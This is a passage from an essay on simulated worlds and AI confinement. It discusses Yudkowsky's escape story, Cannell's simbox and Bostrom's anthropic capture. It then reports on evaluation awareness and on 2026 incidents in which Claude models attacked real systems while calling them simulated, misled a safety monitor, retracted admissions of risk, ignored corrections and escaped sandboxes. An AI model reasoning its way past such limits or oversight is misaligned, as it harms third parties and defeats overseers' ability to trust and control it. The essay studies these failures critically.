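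Physicists work out that the grids are successive pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space, which nobody has ever seen. They discard a rival theory when the second grid contradicts it, and they use the third to correct their equations of motion. Much later, the pictures show creatures with tentacles trying to teach people the word for "rock". By then people are reasonably certain that their universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer. After concluding that the creatures are not very bright, the people hide their own intelligence and escape. Between the creatures' first attempt to talk and their loss of control, three days pass for them and half a billion years for the people inside.

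Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. Two frames are enough to estimate a speed, and a third shows whether the speed is changing. He adds that the superintelligence might consider Newton's theory more likely.

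He accepts a limit on what anyone can learn from data. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, so ten bits can narrow them by a factor of about a thousand. A bit adds nothing if it repeats earlier data or is uncorrelated with what you want to know. But the limit is very high. It is the limit of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates them all on the evidence. No real system could do this, because it would take infinite computing power.

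The pseudonymous writer titotal examined the claim about the webcam in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Suppose the webcam shows two apples falling. Newton's theory says that masses attract each other, but these apples fall side by side and do not visibly move towards each other. To anyone who had never heard of the Earth, this would look like evidence against Newton. To keep the theory, the observer would have to postulate an unseen object about 10^25 times as massive as anything in view, with its centre millions of times further away.

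Yudkowsky's defenders found this less difficult. They argued that a superintelligence would assume the universe extends beyond the picture, and that once it had thought of attraction between masses, it could easily think of planets. One of them estimated that a program for general relativity would take up less than a kilobyte, whereas a few images could contain megabytes. In Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis that takes k bits to write down starts with a weight of roughly 2^-k, so about k bits of evidence in its favour can make up for its complexity. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so two megabytes of images, or about 16 million bits, seems more than enough.

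The file contains less useful evidence than its size suggests, however, because most of the data in a picture of an apple concerns light and colour, and successive frames are largely repetition, which by Yudkowsky's own rule adds nothing. Critics also pointed out that, to connect the theory to the picture, the hypothesis must include a camera, a planet and apples, which may take far more bits to describe than the laws of physics. Many other programs would fit the same frames, and a false theory that made the apples easier to describe could rank above the true one.

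I think the critics are right that three frames would not give anyone good reason to believe general relativity. Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be under consideration, which is more plausible, but considering a theory is much less useful than having good reason to believe it. The difference between suspecting and knowing matters for a confined mind. It could suspect that it lives in a simulation using only general ideas such as computation and design, which it could develop from mathematics and from building things in its own world. To influence its makers, it would have to know something about them in particular. Another participant in these debates objected that a mind could work out the size of our planet, and that we breathe oxygen and see in three colours, and still be left with a wide range of possibilities for our psychology. Keeping information out may therefore do little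 to stop a very intelligent mind from asking whether anyone is outside, but much more to stop it from learning what they are like.

The people in the story also have ten years to study each of the early frames and, in the end, half a billion years to think. Developers decide how much computing power a virtual world receives, and would probably notice if an inhabitant needed as much as a civilisation would.

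### Whether isolation would prevent superintelligence

Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, raised an almost opposite objection. In "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out" (2012), he argued that intelligence depends on a body and on interaction with a rich environment, so a mind cut off from the real world would never become superintelligent. If so, confinement would be safe, but it could not be used to develop superintelligence.

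Chalmers replies that if a body and a culture are essential to intelligence, developers can provide them, either by giving the AI a robotic body among other intelligent systems or by simulating its physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain. This would take more computing power, but he thinks it would not otherwise affect his argument. Heylighen had also suggested that machines might lack values, which could halt an intelligence explosion. Chalmers answers that the only reason Heylighen gives is that values need a rich environment, which is no problem for an AI that has one.

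This answers the claim that isolation makes superintelligence impossible, but it makes Chalmers's safety advice harder to follow. If developers give the inhabitants a rich culture by copying ours, they also give them the information about us that he wants to keep out. Inhabitants who have to create their own culture could take a very long time to do it.

### Cannell's simbox

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed the most detailed version of the idea in 2022. His *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* describes simulated worlds, called simboxes (short for simulation sandboxes), for testing whether an AI design produces agents that care about others. The simplest would be a text adventure run by a language model, a more complex one might resemble the building game Minecraft, and the most elaborate would resemble *The Matrix* in a fantasy setting.

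Agents would be born and die in these worlds without learning that they were simulated. They would have no words for computation or simulation, and magic would take the place of technology. Their senses would suit their own world, so an agent raised in a cartoon would find our world as strange as we would find one with four dimensions of space. Cannell relies more on the agents' ignorance than on low intelligence. He says that if John von Neumann, a great twentieth-century mathematician, had grown up in a village in 400 BCE, he might have become a Plato but would more likely have become a farmer. Cannell therefore thinks that even a design capable of superhuman intelligence would be safe to test in a primitive world.

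The agents would grow up, cooperate and compete until one of them gained enough power to decide the fate of its world. It might then have to choose between giving up its own life to bring all the other agents back to life, and ruling permanently to their detriment. Human judges would score its conduct and could inspect its thoughts. The agents would never receive the scores, so they could not learn to please the judges. The developers could also take the other agents, living or dead, out of several such worlds and ask which winner's world they would like to return to.

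Cannell worries less about agents escaping than about their coming to believe in divine judgement. An agent that expects a reward in the afterlife has a selfish reason to behave well, so its good behaviour reveals little about its values. Cannell notes that belief in an afterlife and judgement has arisen repeatedly in human history, which suggests that the problem would be common, and he jokes that if our world is a simbox, it seems poorly designed. He finds some encouragement in Confucianism, which pays little attention to the afterlife, and in the variety of Greek philosophy. He suggests building worlds without a doctrine of judgement or, failing that, worlds whose gods reward something unrelated to good behaviour. The Aztecs, for example, believed in a paradise reserved for people who died by lightning or drowning.

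Here the makers would deliberately encourage false beliefs, as Descartes feared his own maker might. Chalmers's argument that people in a simulation have mostly true beliefs would apply to the agents' beliefs about tables but not to their religious beliefs. Cannell thinks developers owe the agents something. He proposes storing every agent of moral worth so that someone can revive it later, and estimates that storing the agents would cost far less than running them. This partly addresses Chalmers's worry about genocide, provided that somebody eventually revives them.

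The main objection concerned the agents' training data. In the discussion of Cannell's post *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, a commenter called beren pointed out that AI models train quickly because human civilisation has already produced their data. Agents in a simbox could not have that data, since it describes humans, computers and simulations. Their world would have to generate its own, which might take as much computation as simulating a civilisation. Developers could reuse the resulting data to test many designs, but producing it even once would take a lot of computation.

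Cannell replied that an agent with human-like learning would need only about 20 years of experience, whatever century its world resembled, and that running many copies in parallel could make this about 100 times faster. He cited VPT, a system that reached expert level at Minecraft after the equivalent of ten years of human play. He also said developers could supply books and legends that suited the world and filter out anything modern.

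His reply depends on the kind of AI that people build, and he told beren to forget about language models for the moment. But the most capable systems since then have been built on language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, including works on AI and simulation. Developers could not make such a system ignorant of these subjects by confining it in a virtual world after training. The simbox could still be used to test agents that learn from scratch, but developers would have to give up the source of data that has worked best.

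Cannell wants to evaluate designs more than individual agents, so developers would take a design that had done well in the simulation and train it again in the real world. In the same discussion, the researcher Steven Byrnes raised a difficulty with this step. Cannell's method needs some signal that directs the agent's concern towards other people, and that signal would have to work with real people too. If an agent learned to care about villagers in a world of magic, that would not show that the same design would learn to care about us.

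### Anthropic capture

Bostrom had earlier suggested that the belief Cannell wanted to prevent might be useful. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he proposed that an AI might behave well because it was unsure whether it was in a simulation, and called this "anthropic capture". Simulating an early superintelligence would take little computing power by the standards of more advanced civilisations, so they could run a great many copies of one. By the reasoning of the simulation argument, a real AI might then think it was probably simulated, and act as it thought the simulators would want.

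Suppose an AI could try to seize control of its world. It values the attempt at 100 if the world is real and at 0 if the world is simulated, because the simulators would stop it. It values cooperating at 10 either way. If the AI assigns probability p to being in a simulation, the attempt is worth 100 × (1 − p), which is less than 10 only if p is above 90%. An AI with modest aims that valued control of a real world at only 12 would prefer to cooperate once p was above about 17%. Doubt about whether the world is real is therefore most effective with an AI that has little to gain by seizing control.

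The calculation assumes that the simulators reward cooperation with humans. They might reward something else, or be curious about what an AI does when it wins, and the AI has little evidence either way. Blaise Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God faces the same difficulty, since a different god might punish the belief. Doubt about whether its world is real could also make an AI more dangerous. If it decided that the people around it were simulated and had no experiences, it would have less reason to avoid harming them.

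Anthropic capture also conflicts with the purpose of Cannell's tests. An AI that behaves well because it thinks it may be in a simulation gives its developers no evidence about how it would behave if it were sure the world was real.

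## What AI models inferred about their own surroundings, 2025 and 2026

Developers did not follow Chalmers's advice to keep information about humans away from AI systems. The leading models learn from human writing, so they have information about people, software tests and simulations before anyone gives them a task. A model still has to infer whether its task is a test or real work, and in 2026 several models got this badly wrong.

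### Telling a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell whether people are testing it or using it. Developers rely on tests to predict how a model will behave in use, and these predictions may fail if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which were tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect record scores 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of a model using software tools to carry out a task. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the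 best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found two weaknesses in this design. Needham and colleagues had put the same five questions to every model, although questions that work well with one model can work badly with another. They had also mixed transcripts written by different models, and every model that *EvalDetectBench* tried rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than the others. *EvalDetectBench* used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and chose up to five questions separately for each of 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, without correcting for differences between the models that wrote the transcripts. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The transcripts differ from those of 2025, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 does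 not measure a year's progress.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, and may not act on it if it does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap (a difference in how readily they obeyed) of more than 1%. But *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which models took more covert actions after researchers removed the models' reasoning about being in a test. The problem has already affected safety assessments. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

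### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three cases involving Claude models. Each model was doing a security exercise that required it to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. Anthropic's instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises had left it connected to the real internet. The models gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to three organisations.

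The developers had accidentally made the real world seem false to their AI models, which is the opposite of the deception Descartes feared from his maker.

Anthropic said in July that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they encountered were simulated. Its evidence was mostly the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A model's training data ends some time before the model is used, so it can mistake the real date for an invented one.

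A false belief can still be justified, as the new evil demon problem suggests, so the models might have had a good excuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, examined how well they had weighed their evidence and judged them much more harshly. The company said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when it had only Claude's word for it. It now thought that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated.

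### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

To test for bias, Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received from its software tools to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. Mythos 5 itself had clearly taken the evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It described what it saw as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and did not raise the question in 27%.

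The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos 5. Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, whereas Mythos 5 was busy with a task. Mythos 5 had also read that there was no internet access, which the copies had not, and this gave it a reason to think a simulation more likely overall. But that statement does not explain why Mythos 5 found so little evidence against a simulation.

Other results also suggest that the model's stated view depended on things other than evidence. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 had settled on its plan, it answered yes up to 88% of the time. The figure later fell to almost zero, even though signs of a real internet had accumulated. It rose to about 40% when software condensed the record to save space, which adds no evidence about the internet. The model was also about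 twice as likely to admit possible harm if Anthropic described its answer as a private note that operators would not read.

Anthropic then replayed the moment before the model committed to the plan, and added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. When Anthropic instead added a line explicitly saying that the machine was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model abandoned its original route in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

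Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 19% of these, one tool's output described the surroundings as real. The output of these tools can include made-up details, so Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express.

The model's reasoning also misled an AI monitor meant to catch dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the accompanying reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. Chalmers had worried that a confined AI would talk its observers into something, but Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor without being addressed to it.

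### The model that decided the internet was a replica

The second model, an unreleased research model of about the same ability, took the question more seriously. After the machine it was supposed to attack shut down, it wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on whether the internet it could reach was real, and ran tests. A security certificate matched the genuine one exactly, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet, set in the future.

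Copies of the model that saw the evidence one piece at a time thought that 66% of it indicated a real system. In its own reasoning, the model had classified 31% as indicating a real system, 38% as indicating a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays, so the original run was not a fluke. When Anthropic later asked whether its reasoning had been biased, the model always conceded at least some bias, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and said the internet was real.

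The model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. In July Anthropic had presented this as a sign that newer models behave better. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never did when the inserted statement was that the target was simulated. The model's belief about the target therefore had a strong effect on its actions, more than the evidence alone had.

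The task may have encouraged the mistake. With its target gone, the model could not succeed unless it found another one, and if the internet was simulated, it would be full of legitimate targets. In another replay, Anthropic gave the model a way to end the task without penalty. The model used this option every time within four turns of finding that its target was down.

### How far the evidence should have moved them

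Both models reasonably expected a simulation at first. Anthropic had told them they were in one, and much of their training had taken place in simulated environments, which the company suspects may have biased them. Bostrom's reasoning about proportions would also support this expectation in a mind that had mostly encountered simulations.

But even a strong expectation should give way to enough evidence. Suppose a model starts out 5% confident that the internet is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. It then makes ten independent observations, each twice as likely if the internet is real as if it is simulated. By Bayes's rule, each observation doubles the odds:

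odds that it is real = (1/19) × 2^10 = 1,024/19, or about 54 to 1

The model should now be about 98% confident that the internet is real. It should have considered this more likely than not after the fifth observation, when the odds reached 32 to 19. These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the observations being independent. If all ten depended on a single fact, they might count as one, and the model should be only about 10% confident.

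A perfect replica, by contrast, predicts exactly the same observations as the real internet, so no observation can favour one over the other. If the model assigned all of the remaining 95% to a perfect replica, it would stay 5% confident that the internet was real, however much it saw. For the same reason, no observation can count against the sceptic's hypothesis that we are brains in vats.

The model can still ask how likely a perfect replica was to begin with. Copying the internet so well that no test could expose it would be an extraordinary amount of work for a security exercise. Suppose the model gives this 1%, and gives 94% to an ordinary simulation of the kind that developers actually build. The same ten observations then have this effect:

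| Hypothesis | Before | After ten observations |
|---|---|---|
| The internet is real | 5% | 82% |
| It is a perfect replica | 1% | 16% |
| It is an ordinary simulation | 94% | 2% |

The real internet stays five times as likely as the replica throughout, so the model can never become more than about 83% confident that the internet is real. But it could go back to thinking that it is probably in a simulation only by transferring its confidence in an ordinary simulation to a replica once the evidence turned against the ordinary kind.

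The research model seems to have reasoned inconsistently. It counted missing files and fast replies as signs of a simulation, but when a service worked as the real one would, it concluded that the replica was faithful. If finding a flaw makes a simulation more likely, then looking for a flaw and not finding one must make it less likely. Mythos 5 did much the same when it called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment" after finding a number of real internet domains.

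### When the model accepts that the target is real

All of this evidence about the July incidents comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents over an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026. It did publish a report on 5 November about how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the investigation.

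Another case, however, provides independent evidence. In July, models took unauthorised action on the live internet during security exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's technical report, which recorded 19 instances in 122 attempts at two exercises. AISI knew of no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had connected the models to the internet deliberately.

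On 23 October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI gave the model a summary of its work so far and let it continue. AISI repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person uninvolved in the exercise, but the model attacked just as often. It frequently agreed that an attack would be harmful and then attacked anyway. At other times it argued, wrongly, that the target was simulated. It never argued that a simulated target was real, which makes its errors hard to explain as ordinary confusion.

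This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement was enough to end the original plan. The statement's position may explain some of the difference. Anthropic found that a reminder of which systems the model could touch stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. AISI put its correction in a summary of past work, where the model may have given it less weight. The experiments also used different targets and wording, so this is only a possible explanation.

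Some models have this problem more than others. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the AISI case from one point in the record, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. For Mythos 5 at least, the claim that it was in a simulation looks more like an excuse for continuing than the reason it continued.

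### Acting when the world might be real

In one replay of the July incident, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real and not part of the exercise. It answered 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, the model replied that 5% had been "a lazy hedge" and that the true figure was 1% to 2% or less. This was typical. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and had to explain why it was continuing, it took back what it had admitted 56% of the time, and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

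Even if the new figure had been correct, it would not have justified the action. If completing the exercise is worth 1 and harming a real organisation is 1,000 times as bad, then a 5% chance that the target is real means an expected harm of 50, against a gain of less than 1. At 1%, the expected harm is still 10. Going ahead makes sense only if the chance is below about one in a thousand. A demolition crew that is 95% or even 99% sure a building is empty does not start work, because checking takes little effort compared with the harm it could prevent.

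The harms in these cases were ordinary, and the probability was far from negligible. This reasoning would let a model take the same action if it had good grounds for putting the chance at one in a million. The reasoning therefore avoids the weakness of Pascal's argument about God, which lets any imaginable harm, however improbable, rule out any action.

A more practical objection is that security tests require models to attack things, and a model that refused whenever its target might be real would be useless in a realistic exercise. Developers can deal with this by stating which systems the model has permission to attack, so that it knows what it may do without having to settle what is real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".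 The first wording applies whether or not the internet is real, but the second is a factual claim, and a model that finds it false may conclude that what it has found is part of the exercise.

The third model in the July incidents, Claude Opus 4.7, shows that permission matters separately from whether the target is real. It recognised that it had reached a real company's systems but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it continued to engage with the target 69% of the time, and further evidence that the company was real reduced this only to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

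Bostrom's anthropic capture relied on doubt about reality to restrain an AI, but here doubt gave the models a reason to do what they would otherwise have thought wrong. This makes it hard to test whether newer models have improved. Anthropic built a simulated version of the July exercise and ran each model in it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after saying, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

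Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were in a test. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.
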